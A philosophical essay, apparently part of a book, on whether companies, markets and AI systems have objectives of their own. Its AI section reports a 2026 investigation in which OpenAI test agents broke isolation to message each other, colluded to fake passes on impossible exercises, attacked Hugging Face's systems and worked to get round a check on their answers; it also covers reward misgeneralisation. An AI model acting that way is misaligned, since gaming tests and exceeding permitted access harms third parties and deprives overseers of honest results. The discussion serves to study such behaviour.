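List and Pettit's defenders may reply that the restatement still leaves something out. To judge this reply, we need to distinguish the claim that group attitudes depend wholly on individual ones from the claim that we can translate statements about group attitudes into statements about individuals. The relevant kind of dependence is called supervenience, which means that a group's attitudes cannot differ unless something differs in what its members think or do, including how they have organised themselves.

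The court illustrates the difference. Each judge can take any of four consistent positions on the two conditions, so three judges can combine in 4³ = 64 ways. The combination and the court's rule together determine the verdict, but we can't work backwards from a finding of liability to the combination that produced it. When the court derives its verdict from its votes on the conditions, 16 of the 64 combinations lead to liability, and when it votes directly on liability, 10 do.

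Ludwig can still easily translate a claim about a three-judge court by saying that at least two judges accept each condition and all three accept the rule for deriving a verdict. Nobody could write out the corresponding sentence for an oil company with fifty thousand employees, but the company's attitudes might depend on individuals just as completely as the court's do. *The Normative Standing of Group Agents* (2012) attributes this position to List and Pettit, who deny that we can analyse a group's attitudes in terms of its members' attitudes but also reject explanations that posit forces above individuals.

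List nonetheless argues that group agents are real. Economists explain what firms do by treating them as agents that maximise expected profit, and some theorists of international relations treated the United States and the Soviet Union as rational players in the Cold War. If scientists can't explain a thing's behaviour without ascribing some property to it, List argues, we have good but not conclusive reason to believe that it has that property. He says we believe in physical forces for the same reason.

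The argument is weakest in its claim that social science can't do without such ascriptions. List himself calls the Cold War models somewhat simplistic. A historian could tell the same story through Kennedy, Khrushchev and their advisers, so perhaps we speak of what Moscow wanted only to save time.

A better example for List is one in which the individuals could easily have been different. Suppose an airline matches its rival's fares every spring for twenty years, while five different people run the pricing department. Describing who sent which email to whom could explain each decision, but it would leave out that the airline was going to match those fares whoever ran the department. Dennett made much the same reply about the Martians and the stockbroker.

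That reply is a good reason to say that the airline was trying to match its rival. It doesn't refute Ludwig, who can say that the airline's rules would have led any competent person in that office to do the same. Both sides can accept that "the company wants growth" is often true. They disagree about whether it describes anything beyond the company's people and their rules. If Ludwig is right, companies are no exception to the claim that only persons have objectives, because a company's objectives belong to individual people.

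### Whether a group agent is a person

Even if companies have objectives, they might not be an exception to the claim that only persons can have them, because companies might be persons too. A person need not be human, so if a company can reflect on its objectives, answer for them and make commitments, it is a person. List and Pettit accept something like this, since they call group agents artificial persons.

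Pettit bases his argument on commitments. Someone who reports an intention and then fails to act on it can say that she misread her own mind or that she has since changed it. In Pettit's terms, she *avows* an intention if she gives up the first excuse, and *pledges* it if she gives up both.

Pettit argues that when authorised people speak for a company, they settle what it intends rather than discover it, so they can't be mistaken about its intentions. A company's statements of its intentions are therefore avowals. A company can also make pledges when it has enough to gain from being reliable, as companies that borrow money usually do.

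Pettit is right that companies can make commitments that others can hold them to. But a company can still be mistaken about its own intentions. An airline might promise to compensate stranded passengers while its middle managers tell staff to lose the claim forms. Pettit says that the official voice settles a group's attitudes because members go along with it, but these managers don't. The passengers may still have a right to the money, but it is much more doubtful that the airline ever intended to pay them.

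A company also needs to be able to answer for what it does. In 1987 the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank on its way from Zeebrugge to Dover, and almost two hundred people died. List recounts that an inquiry found terrible safety standards throughout the company that ran the ferry, but nobody bore as much legal responsibility as the harm seemed to warrant. List warns against inferring from this that the company itself must have been responsible, because there may sometimes be less responsibility than we would like.

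Instead he asks whether a company can judge its choices to be right or wrong and act on that judgement, whether it has the information it needs, and whether it controls what it does. List thinks a suitably organised company can meet all these conditions, and suggests that the law might refuse to license companies for dangerous work if they don't. A ferry company with no procedure for bringing moral objections to the board would not meet them, though it could still be trying to sail on time. Such a company would be an agent with objectives but not a person. So would a beehive, which Pettit thinks pursues goals through the more or less mechanical behaviour of its bees.

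The philosopher Carol Rovane thinks List and Pettit's position is unstable because they say group agents are real but also give human beings a special status as natural persons. On Rovane's account, nobody is one rational agent by nature. A rational agent exists where thoughts form a single point of view from which to deliberate, and uniting them always takes effort and will. People can unite thoughts within a whole human life, within part of one, or across several lives. When they do so as a group, Rovane argues, they typically lose some of the unity of their own lives, because some of each person's thoughts belong to the group's point of view.

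List answers part of this by basing the special moral status of human beings on consciousness rather than rational unity. Human beings and many animals are conscious, in the sense that there is something it is like to be them, but as far as we can tell, companies are not. Someone could therefore accept everything Rovane says about rational unity and still treat human beings differently from companies.

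Rovane's claim about divided lives seems too strong for most institutions. A director deciding whether to resign weighs the company's prospects against her own health and time with her children. She can consider her thoughts as a director alongside all her others, which suggests that her life still has one point of view that includes her job. Rovane may be right about people whom an institution has absorbed more completely, such as members of a strict religious order.

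List and Pettit begin with a functional account of agency, on which an agent needs only beliefs, desires and a way of turning them into action. They later add reasoning and critical reflection. Pauer-Studer raises a different objection, that these can't simply be added. On this view, unlike a robot, which is whatever its program makes it, an agent must be able to ask whether its procedures are suitable, so something must make it an agent before it chooses them.

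Pauer-Studer's alternative draws on Christine Korsgaard and David Velleman. Korsgaard compares an agent to a house, which can be badly built but isn't a house at all unless its walls and roof are arranged to give shelter. In the same way, certain standards are part of what it is to be an agent. Velleman's main standard is intelligibility, or doing what makes sense to oneself. For a group, Pauer-Studer argues, what makes sense depends on its constitution, which makes it a university, a trade union or a cartel. This helps explain why different groups should decide in different ways. It makes sense for a court to derive its verdicts from its findings, since it owes people reasons, while a film club choosing Friday's film can just vote.

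This account of how a group becomes an agent is still incomplete, because the founders choose the constitution before the group exists, so the group can't have chosen it by its own standards. Pauer-Studer can reply that no human being chose the standards she grew up with either, and that she can examine them now. That is a good reply, but it concerns how an agent becomes answerable for its objectives. Having an objective doesn't require a constitution, since the cat at the mousehole has none and is still trying to catch a mouse.

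### Firms and markets

People talk about what the market wants almost as readily as they talk about what a firm wants. The economist Friedrich Hayek gave a reason for treating them differently. In *Kinds of Order in Society*, Hayek (1981) describes an organisation as an order that somebody plans for particular ends. A spontaneous order forms when many individuals respond to their own circumstances and follow some common rules. Languages and crystals are spontaneous orders. A chemist can create the conditions in which a crystal will grow, but can't put each molecule in its place.

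The market is Hayek's main example. Suppose frost kills part of the coffee crop in Brazil. The price rises, and a café owner in Leeds who knows nothing about the frost buys fewer beans and promotes tea instead. The available coffee lasts longer, as if somebody had rationed it. The growers want to save their farms and the café owner wants to pay her rent, and none of them has to be trying to conserve the world's coffee.

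A market does correct itself. In a simple textbook model, the price *p* changes according to

d*p*/d*t* = *k*(*D* − *S*),

where *D* is the amount that people want to buy at that price, *S* is the amount they want to sell and *k* is a positive constant. The price rises when there is a shortage and falls when there is a glut. But the marble in the bowl also corrects its position, and it isn't trying to get anywhere. Unlike the airline's pricing department, the market for coffee has no procedure for adopting a goal and no office that could abandon one. What it reaches is a result, and the regular movement towards it is a tendency.

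Many cases fall between Hayek's constructed and spontaneous orders. Cato Unbound (2009) published the objection that the two do not differ in principle. Hayek himself says that a large organisation must rely on general rules, because the people at the top don't know enough to direct every detail. He also says that every complex society combines both kinds of order. A stock exchange, for instance, is an organisation with staff and a budget, and the trading it hosts is a market. We can still say that the exchange, unlike the market, has objectives, such as getting more companies to list their shares.

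The distinction is also weaker evidence than it may seem that firms have objectives of their own. Hayek, in a passage that Cato Unbound quotes, describes constructed orders as serving "a purpose of the maker". A gun also serves its maker's purpose, but has none of its own, and we could say the same of a firm that only ever did what its founder wanted. Better evidence is that a firm can keep pursuing an objective after its founder has died, when nobody who now works there would have chosen that objective.

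### Why a member should serve the objective

Even if the company really does want growth, an employee can still ask why she should stay late to help it grow.

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert would look for a joint commitment. Her best-known example is two people out for a walk together. If one strides ahead without a word, the other can rightly complain, even though neither made an explicit promise. Gilbert thinks they have jointly committed themselves to walking as a body. They can cancel the commitment only together, and until they do, each owes it to the other to play a part. On this view, an institution is a larger and more formal case of joint commitment.

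Michael Bratman's account of acting together assumes less than Gilbert's. When two people share an intention to paint a house, each intends that they paint it, each means to do so through plans that fit with the other's, and all of this is common knowledge between them. If one wants red and the other blue, they need to agree on a colour, because otherwise their intentions will fail. But they may owe each other nothing. Bratman imagines singers who agree to a duet while telling each other that neither is under any obligation. Gilbert has to say either that they are obligated after all or that they aren't really singing together, and neither is easy to believe. Still, most people who share a plan come to rely on each other, and then walking out usually wrongs somebody.

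Neither account fits the member of staff very well. She may never have met the directors, and she may not care whether the company grows. Pettit says members of a group agent must take part intentionally, but they need not be willing. His example is workers who accept a job because they would otherwise starve. They know what they are contributing to, so they help make up a group agent. It would be strange if that alone gave them a reason to want the company to prosper. Gilbert holds that people can bind themselves to each other even under coercion, but she can add that other considerations may outweigh what they owe.

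The duties of a role are a more promising source of reasons. A ship's doctor has a reason the other passengers don't have to get out of bed for a seasick passenger, because she accepted the post and people sailed relying on her. Likewise, the member of staff has a reason to stay late if she agreed to do so in busy weeks and her colleagues will otherwise have to cover for her. The company's objective helps determine what her job involves this week, but her reason to stay comes from what she agreed to and from the people who depend on her. If her contract lets her leave at five and nobody will suffer, the company's objective of growth gives her no reason to stay.

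Roles don't always provide reasons either. The treasurer of a protection racket has a role, and his colleagues rely on him to collect the money, but most of us would deny that this gives him a reason to threaten a shopkeeper. List's view of institutional rights can explain why. He thinks institutions don't matter in themselves, so they should have rights only where this serves the interests of human beings and perhaps some animals. The same principle suggests that an institution's aims should count in our decisions only because of how they affect individuals. A hospital's aim of shorter waiting lists counts because patients are in pain, while the racket's aims count only against it because they harm shopkeepers.

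### A pension fund with an unwanted rule

These views all give different answers about a fund whose rules require something no trustee now wants. Suppose the founders of a pension fund for shipyard workers required a fifth of its money always to be on loan to the yard, because they thought a busy yard was the best security for its workers' old age. The founders are dead. All seven present trustees think the loans are too risky, but they can't change the rule unless the members vote for it. So every quarter they check the figures, and if the loans have fallen below a fifth, they lend the yard more.

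Quinton's formula gives the wrong answer here. No trustee favours the loans, so it implies that the fund doesn't either, and anyone who relied on it would expect the lending to stop. French and Pettit would say that the fund is trying to keep a fifth of its money in the yard. Ludwig can agree that this is true and point out that "no trustee wants it" is ambiguous. None of the trustees would make the loans if they were free to choose, but all of them intend to make them while they hold office. On his account, the fund's objective consists in those intentions and the rule that gives rise to them.

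The rule would not be enough without the intentions. If the trustees stopped checking and the loans gradually fell to a twentieth without anyone noticing, the rule would still be in the deed, but nothing would be trying to bring about what it requires. An institution can lose an objective in this way long before anyone removes it from the deed.

A trustee's reason to approve the next loan seems to come from what the trustees owe the fund's members. They took working people's money on stated terms, and they owe it to those people to keep to the terms or change them properly. The seven trustees all dislike the rule, but it seems plain that they can't get rid of this reason just by agreeing among themselves. They could if it came only from a joint commitment among them, or from a shared intention of Bratman's kind. Gilbert could include the members in the joint commitment, but many of them have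 never read the rules, and the trustees would owe them just as much if they had joined without a thought.

Pauer-Studer's account gives the trustees grounds for complaint. The constitution makes this body a pension fund, and it makes little sense for a pension fund to risk the pensions. On List's view, they have a reason to ask the members for a change and to explain the danger clearly. It is harder to say whether they should keep lending in the meantime. The members benefit from trustees who follow all the rules, but not if the yard is about to go bankrupt and their savings would be lost.

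Now suppose the last pensioner has died, the yard has new owners who can borrow elsewhere, and no heir, creditor or worker has any claim on the money. The conscientious trustees still meet every quarter and top up the loans. The fund is still trying to keep a fifth of its money in the yard, but it is hard to find anyone with a reason to help.

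## AI systems: whose objective is it?

A company consists of people who want things. An AI system doesn't, but engineers train it, a firm sells it and a customer gives it a job. So when someone mentions an AI system's objective, they may mean any of four things.

Suppose a firm builds a delivery robot because it wants customers to receive what they ordered, which is the developer's intention. Engineers train the robot in a simulator that awards a point whenever a parcel reaches the right doorstep, and they keep adjusting the robot's program to raise the score. They call such a score an objective function, but it is only a formula, and it doesn't quite match what the firm wants, since thieves take parcels from doorsteps. A customer then tells the robot to take a cake to number 12, which is the user's request.

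In the simulator, the right house always happened to have its porch lamp on. The lamp at number 12 is broken, so the robot rolls past and leaves the cake under the lamp at number 14. One wrong delivery might be a malfunction, but if the robot also steers round a parked van to reach a lit porch, and heads for a different house when someone switches the lamp off, it seems to be trying to put parcels under lit lamps. Nobody wanted or asked for that, and the score didn't reward it as such, but in the simulator a robot that looked for lamps earned as many points as one that looked for the right address.

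The mathematician Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, warns against assuming that a system trained to maximise a reward will seek that reward once people put it to use. Often it doesn't, especially in surroundings unlike those it trained in. Likewise, the goal that guides plankton up and down differs from the function of that movement. Levine thinks a theory that could predict a system's goals from its training would be an important advance.

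### The operator's goal

Many people would say that software can't have goals, and that "the robot's goal" just means the goal of whoever operates it. They are right about a lot of software. When a calculator multiplies 7 by 8, only the person pressing the keys has a goal.

Levine agrees about calculators, and about compilers, which translate code into a form a machine can run. He finds the view harder to hold for AI agents that browse the web, write programs and carry out long projects. He observes that when such an agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do.

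People ask what a jammed printer is trying to do, so asking the same of an AI agent is little evidence that it has an objective. It matters more whether the answer helps us predict what the agent will do. Suppose the operator wanted to go to Birmingham, England, and the agent booked a flight to Birmingham, Alabama. If the agent is trying to arrange a trip to Alabama, we can predict that it will also look for a hotel there. We couldn't have predicted the flight or the hotel search from the operator's goal alone.

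A defender of the operator's view needs a way to tell when a goal belongs to someone else. The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) suggest one in *AI Wellbeing*. A marionette has no beliefs or desires of its own, however complicated its behavior, because the puppeteer's thoughts about its movements explain everything it does. The operator of an AI agent usually has no thoughts about which web pages the agent will open next, so the agent is not a marionette in this sense.

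Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply the same test to companies. If Microsoft sues Google, a lawyer has to file the papers, and her beliefs about what Microsoft is doing help explain why she files them. They conclude that Microsoft doesn't really have beliefs and desires, and the pension fund with the unwanted rule would presumably fail the test for the same reason.

But the test seems too strict. A recruit on parade turns left because his sergeant has decided that he should, but he is still trying to turn left. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could reply that the recruit has a life off the parade ground that the sergeant's decisions don't explain. That shows he isn't a marionette in general, but his left turn would be his own attempt even without that life. The marionette is different because nothing inside it guides its movements.

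### A goal from another agent

Levine also gives an example of a goal that no operator seems to have had. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Levine, hundreds of agents adopted the goal of hacking the site, and they got it from another AI agent, not from a human.

We can check this against METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI systems, worked on the investigation at OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning the agents wrote out as they worked.

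OpenAI had given the agents exercises in attacking software and told them to use one particular weakness in each target. Some of the exercises were impossible. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and many began working together to get a passing mark by other means. This effort led to the attack on Hugging Face. METR thinks the main purpose of the attack was to learn how the automatic scoring worked. About 700 agents took part, although they recognised that it was outside their assigned task.

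Levine is therefore right that agents took up the attack at the prompting of other agents. However, METR describes requests and assignments from several agents, and the attack served an earlier aim of passing a test that people had set. OpenAI wanted to find out how well the agents could do the exercises as set, and it would have learned nothing about that from a faked pass. This is an objection to defending the operator's view by saying that the agents were pursuing OpenAI's goal by improper means.

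Even the aim of passing the test doesn't explain everything the agents did. Some of them ran experiments that put their own chances of passing at risk, because the results might help the others. The agents also worked hard to get round a check on how they had obtained their answers. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never put this check in place. We can explain the agents' efforts by their mistake about the check, just as we can explain why a lion crouches on the wrong side of a buffalo by her misjudgement.

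The details are uncertain because the transcripts were so long that METR handed much of the analysis to other AI agents, which made mistakes and often accepted the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. METR worries that this may have made the agents' activities look more impressive and better coordinated than they were.

One researcher also told METR that training had taught the agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which could explain why they responded to each other's requests. If so, OpenAI's training helps explain how they came to have the goal, but that doesn't make it OpenAI's goal. A girl may play chess only because her father taught her to love it, but when she tries to win a game, winning is her objective.

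### Measuring an objective

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure, based on Dennett's intentional stance, of how far a system is pursuing a particular goal. The measure is how much better than chance we can predict the system's behaviour by supposing that it is trying to maximise a given utility function.

Their example is a mouse with a piece of cheese to its left or right. The mouse can tell which side the cheese is on, and goes left or right. We suppose that it wants the cheese, without assuming that it is good at getting it. For every possible success rate, we construct a model mouse that reaches the cheese at that rate and is otherwise as random as possible. We then choose the model that best predicts what the real mouse does, and compare its predictions with those made by tossing a coin.

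The measure uses logarithms of probabilities. If the model gives probability *q* to what the mouse actually does, and the mouse has *n* options, the model's advantage over chance on that occasion is

log₂ *q* − log₂(1/*n*).

The mouse's score is the average advantage of the best model. When there are two options and the mouse goes to the cheese with probability *p*, the best model does so with probability *p* as well, and the score in bits is

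*G* = 1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 1 bit, because the model predicts with certainty what a coin would get right half the time. Now suppose the mouse goes to the cheese 90% of the time. On those occasions the model gains log₂(0.9/0.5), or about 0.85 bits. On the other 10% it loses log₂(0.5/0.1), or about 2.32 bits. The average is

0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 2.32 ≈ 0.53 bits.

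A mouse that chooses at random scores 0. MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, so their perfect mouse scores 0.69 instead of 1. Their mouse that succeeds 80% of the time scores 0.19, or about 0.28 bits. For a series of decisions, they add up the advantages.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1 bit, because it is still responding to the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could give such a mouse a negative score.

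In one of their experiments, a program had to reach a target area in a small simulated world while avoiding a cliff. As they enlarged the target, the program's score for aiming at it fell, because more ways of behaving would have reached it anyway. When they instead searched for the utility function that best fitted the program's behaviour, the score stayed high, because the program always went to the nearest part of the target and so seemed to be aiming only for that part.

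If we may choose any utility function, we can again choose one that rewards exactly what the system does. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by defining goals over things other than the system's own actions, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese. They accept that if a system's own actions may count as its goal, every system that behaves predictably gets the highest possible score. So measuring how strongly a language model aims at the text it produces would not be very informative.

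A more serious weakness is that the measure compares the supposed goal only with chance. A thermostat that always turns the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm would score a full bit for each decision, just like the perfect mouse. We could predict the thermostat equally well from its wiring, without mentioning a goal, but that doesn't lower its score.

Levine describes a test that does separate thermostats from more capable systems. If someone connects a thermostat to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it will make a cold room colder and keep the air conditioner running as the temperature falls. A system that kept succeeding after changes like this would need to keep track of what its actions do. Levine reports a related theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt. If we know a system's goal, and it performs nearly as well as possible under a wide enough range of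 changes, we can work out an approximate causal model of its surroundings from its behaviour. But the theorem does not show that the system contains such a model.

It also assumes we already know the goal. Levine notes that if we don't, the same behaviour will fit many combinations of goals and beliefs. The delivery robot at number 14 may want to leave the cake under a lit lamp, or it may want to deliver the cake to number 12 and believe it has found the right house.

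### How finely a goal can be specified

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no measure of this kind is objective, because each one shows only how well a formal model fits the system.

In one example, MacDermott and colleagues replace the cheese with a black hole that will swallow the mouse whichever way it goes. A mouse trying to reach the black hole then behaves no differently from one that is wandering about. Behaviour can therefore fail to reveal a goal, and MacDermott and colleagues agree that a low score may mean only that evidence is lacking. But the mouse may still have a goal. Two passengers asleep on the train to Edinburgh will both arrive, even if only one of them meant to go there.

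Another objection is that the measure assumes a single agent acting against a random background. If two mice are after the same cheese and can watch each other, what one should do depends on what it expects the other to do. The calculations quickly become unmanageable as the number of possible decisions grows, which is a serious practical problem for measuring the goals of hundreds of agents that send each other messages.

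Rajcic and Søgaard's most interesting objection is about how finely we can specify a goal. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese, or would any piece do? Does it want to eat the cheese now, or only to have it? An experimenter could answer some of these questions by swapping the cheese for cream cheese or moving it to another maze. But we can always add another condition to the description of the goal, and the mouse's behavior so far may fit both descriptions.

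The same is true of people. A woman who goes out for coffee may never have considered whether she would accept decaffeinated, and perhaps nothing settles the matter until someone offers it to her, but it would still be wrong to say she went out for stamps. So Rajcic and Søgaard give good reason to doubt that every goal has one exact description, but not to think that anyone may describe it as they please. Their point still matters in practice, because a system whose goal is to finish a task and one whose goal is to finish it no matter what may behave identically until somebody tries to stop them.

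### Looking inside

Since we can't tell from behaviour alone whether the delivery robot has an odd goal or a false belief, we might look for evidence inside the system. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, did this with GPT-OSS-20B, a language model made by OpenAI. They gave it a text map of a grid, with symbols for the walls, the model's position and a goal square, and asked it to reach the goal one step at a time. The grids were 7 to 15 squares on each side and ranged from open floors to mazes.

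The model made a best possible move about 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest. It did about equally well when the researchers rotated or reflected a grid or swapped the start and the goal, so it was probably not relying on an accidental feature of the layout.

Keys distracted the model, however. When a locked door blocked its way, it always fetched the key and reached the goal. When the researchers removed the door, the key became useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its suboptimal moves took it towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned during training to associate keys with progress in games. Like the lit porch, the key drew the system away from what the user asked for. But the model left the key alone in most runs, so it would be an exaggeration to say that its objective was to collect keys.

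Arghal and colleagues then trained probes, small programs for reading information from a model's internal activity. The better of two kinds of probe correctly identified about 70% of the squares in the grid. On average, it placed both the model and the goal less than two steps from their true positions.

About 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been good ones if the grid had matched the probe's map. This suggests that the model often aimed at the goal but was mistaken about where things were. Some of these matches must be luck, because in an open grid two of the four possible moves are often equally good. In the densest mazes, where luck should help less, the figure was 37%.

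Other probes tested for plans. The best accuracy for the model's next move was 66%, compared with 25% for guessing. For the next five moves in the right order, it was about 7%, compared with about 0.1% for guessing.

The study leaves open whether the information the probes found guides the model. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers altered the model's internal activity, and its choices changed only when they altered every layer at once. A system can also contain information about where a goal is without trying to reach it, as a spectator at a race knows where the finishing line is. The evidence of plans makes it more likely that the model was trying to reach the goal square, but someone who thinks an objective must be an inner state that causes behaviour would want evidence of the causal link.

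### Whether success would be good for the system

Even if an AI system has objectives, our reason to help it might come from its operator's need to get the job done. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that some systems may give us reasons more directly, because they have wellbeing, meaning that things can go well or badly for them.

In a language agent, a program keeps written records of what the agent has observed, wants and plans, and uses a language model to decide what the agent should do next. In 2023, Park and colleagues put a group of these agents in a simulated town called Smallville. One agent's description gave it the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It visited and invited every resident, asked what they would like to do, and included their suggestions in its plans.

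Many theories imply that this agent wanted to hold a party. Dennett's does, because the goal makes sense of a long list of conversations that otherwise have little in common. So does the view that to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think the agent even satisfies Fodor's stricter theory, since the agent's memory contains sentences about what it wants, and those sentences affect what it does. According to a popular theory of wellbeing, someone's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. Combined with any of these accounts of desire, that theory implies that the party is good for the agent.

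Language agents could have wellbeing on other theories too. On some, knowledge and achievement are good for whoever has them, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think an AI system could have both. The case is harder to make if only pleasure matters. If pleasure is a particular kind of feeling, language agents probably don't have it, but if an experience is pleasant because one desires it, perhaps they could.

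If Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are right, anyone about to shut down Smallville on 13 February has at least a slight reason to wait until the party is over. It would also follow that a programmer could create more such reasons by typing more wishes into the agents' descriptions, which is hard to believe. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini claim only that language agents are likely enough to have wellbeing that we should take the possibility seriously.

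Critics of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini hold that nothing can be good or bad for a thing unless it is conscious. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini cite Rosati, for example, who says that we don't speak of a living thing's welfare unless there is a way things can be for it. Language agents might satisfy this requirement. On one theory, a mental state is conscious if it is available to many parts of a system at once, and the memory of the Smallville agents may already work like that. But Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also reject the requirement. They argue that someone's life can improve while she is asleep if her desires are satisfied. A critic can answer that she is still capable of consciousness. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that a creature might have this capacity all its life and never use it, and it would be strange if an unused capacity made so much difference.

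They also imagine a being that behaves exactly like a human but has no experiences. Suppose it then acquires a single experience, an unchanging field of white. If getting what it wanted did it no good before, it is hard to see why that would change.

This is convincing against the view that any experience will do, but the critic needn't hold that view. Perhaps getting what it wants is good for a creature only if the thing it wants appeals to it in experience. Experiencing a white field doesn't supply that appeal. Lin proposes that only a special kind of desire, one that requires consciousness, matters for welfare. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini call this ad hoc.

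But there is an independent reason to distinguish between kinds of desire. The philosopher Quinn imagined being in a state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees turned off. Even if he sees nothing good in doing this and gets nothing out of it, he may still cross the room, move a chair and plug the radio in, so turning it on is his objective. Yet it would be odd to say that his life gets better with every radio he turns on. Heathwood concludes that wellbeing depends on what genuinely attracts us, which may differ from what we are disposed to do.

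Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that an agent is genuinely attracted to an action if it chose the action by reasoning about how to achieve its basic goals. The Smallville agent chose whom to invite in this way. But its basic goal came from a sentence in its description, and reasoning well about how to hold a party doesn't make the party attractive, just as reasoning carefully about where to find more radios wouldn't make turning them on attractive to Quinn.

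Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini offer another argument for readers who think that ethics exists to help agents with different interests live together. They argue that if a new kind of entity has goals that conflict with ours, and political institutions could reduce the conflict, we should provisionally treat it as having wellbeing. We might well have reason to bargain with such an entity, but we could have that reason even if nothing were good or bad for it, because we would be bargaining to protect ourselves.

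Something's objective is what guides its behaviour, and knowing the objective doesn't tell us whether success would be good for it. A system can therefore have a goal even if it doesn't matter morally whether the system achieves it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face may have been trying to beat the test. If they have no wellbeing, success would have done them no good, and what they wanted matters mainly because knowing it helps us stop them. If they do have wellbeing, their success may have mattered morally, but the people whose systems they broke into still had good reason to keep them out.

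## Turning a process or a society into a person

We can test what a delivery robot is trying to do by switching off a porch lamp and watching where it goes. Nobody can run a test like that on the universe or a nation's destiny, yet people are often confident about what their objectives are. One explanation is anthropomorphism. People see minds so readily that they may attribute one to a process without noticing. Others deliberately posit a larger person to whom the objective belongs.

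### Triangles, trees and the moon

For *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed students a silent film, about two and a half minutes long, in which two triangles and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. They asked 34 of the students to write down what happened. Only one described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms. The others described living things, nearly always people, who chased each other, fought and hid in a house.

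Most viewers seem to supply this story themselves. In *Impaired spontaneous anthropomorphizing despite intact perception and social knowledge* (2004), Andrea Heberlein and Ralph Adolphs report that a woman with damage to the amygdala on both sides of her brain described the film as moving shapes, although she saw them normally and knew how people behave. The other viewers weren't completely wrong to see agency in the film, since Heider and Simmel had planned the movements, but the shapes themselves weren't agents.

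Kelemen, Rottman and Seston (2013), in *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies*, tested whether scientists, who have good reason to resist seeing purposes in nature, succeed in doing so. They asked physical scientists at leading American universities to judge whether statements such as "trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe" were true. Some had 3.2 seconds for each statement and others had as long as they liked. The hurried scientists were wrong about 14 percentage points more often than the others on statements like this one, but only 3 points more often on control statements, which were plainly true or false.

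In a second experiment, academics in the humanities showed the same tendency and, according to The Psychologist, accepted no more of these explanations than the scientists did. Rottman (2017) repeated the experiment in China, where religious and philosophical traditions are very different, and hurrying again lowered people's scores, by 14 points on the purpose statements and 6 on the controls. Kelemen and her colleagues conclude that people explain things by their purpose by default, and that education teaches them to suppress this tendency but does not remove it.

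In *Does speeded decision-making reveal tacit teleological tendencies?* (2022), Roberts, Handley and Polito doubt that hurrying people exposes a hidden belief. They ran the experiment online with 273 people and applied the usual rules for excluding careless participants, which removed 62 of the 162 people who had to hurry but only 11 of the 111 who didn't. The excluded people were also worse at resisting tempting wrong answers, so the remaining groups were no longer alike.

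Their other objection is that people in a hurry also accept more plain falsehoods, such as "houses have doorbells in order to make dogs bark". The average participant who remained accepted these shares of the statements:

| | No time limit | 3.2 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Unwarranted purposes in nature | 38% | 55% |
| Plain falsehoods | 5% | 14% |

Hurrying raised acceptance of the purpose statements by about twice as many percentage points as acceptance of plain falsehoods. But the odds of accepting a purpose statement only doubled, from about 0.6 to 1.2, while the odds of accepting a plain falsehood tripled, from about 0.05 to 0.16. Acceptance of falsehoods also rose more when Roberts and colleagues compared each change with how much people's answers varied. So the result depends partly on the choice of scale, and hurrying may just make people more willing to answer "true".

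The response times are a more serious problem for the idea of a default. If people had to suppress a belief to reject a purpose statement, rejecting one should take longer than accepting one. With no time limit, participants took about 4.5 seconds to reject a statement and 4.4 to accept one, which is not a reliable difference.

Even so, people who had all the time they wanted accepted more than a third of the unwarranted purposes. That is reason to be cautious about trusting the feeling that evolution or history is obviously aiming at something. It is weaker evidence that people are imagining a person, since someone can think that the Earth has a moon in order to control the tides without ever feeling that the sea is angry. In both of the studies by Roberts and colleagues, people who were more prone to anthropomorphism did accept more purposes, but the correlations were only about 0.18 and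 0.19. Squaring them shows that the two measures had less than 4% of their variation in common.

### A company that regrets

People who speak of something as if it had a mind may credit it with only some mental states. In *Intuitions about consciousness* (2008), Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz asked people to rate sentences about an imaginary company, Acme Corp., from 1 ("sounds weird") to 7 ("sounds natural"). Sentences about what Acme believed, wanted or had decided received average ratings from 5.2 to 6.6, while those about what it was feeling or experiencing received averages from 2.1 to 4.7. For example, "Acme Corp. regrets its recent decision" scored 6.1, but "Acme Corp. is feeling regret" scored 2.8. Knobe and Prinz concluded that people will attribute thoughts and intentions to a company, but not feelings, because of what a company is made of.

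Sytsma and Machery, in *How to study Folk Intuitions about Phenomenal Consciousness*, obtained a similar pattern from 51 people but explain it differently. People may find it odd to say that Acme is experiencing great joy because a company can't smile or laugh, and they can't think of anything it would do to show joy. A further 22 people gave 6.2 to "Acme Corporation is suing GenCorp" and 1.2 to "Acme Corporation is eating a burrito with hot sauce", a difference people can notice without a theory of consciousness. Knobe and Prinz had also asked about a chair that a sorceress had given a mind, and people were quite willing to say that it could feel happy or sad (5.6, against 1.8 for the company). Sytsma and Machery suspect that this is because people imagined the chair behaving happily or sadly.

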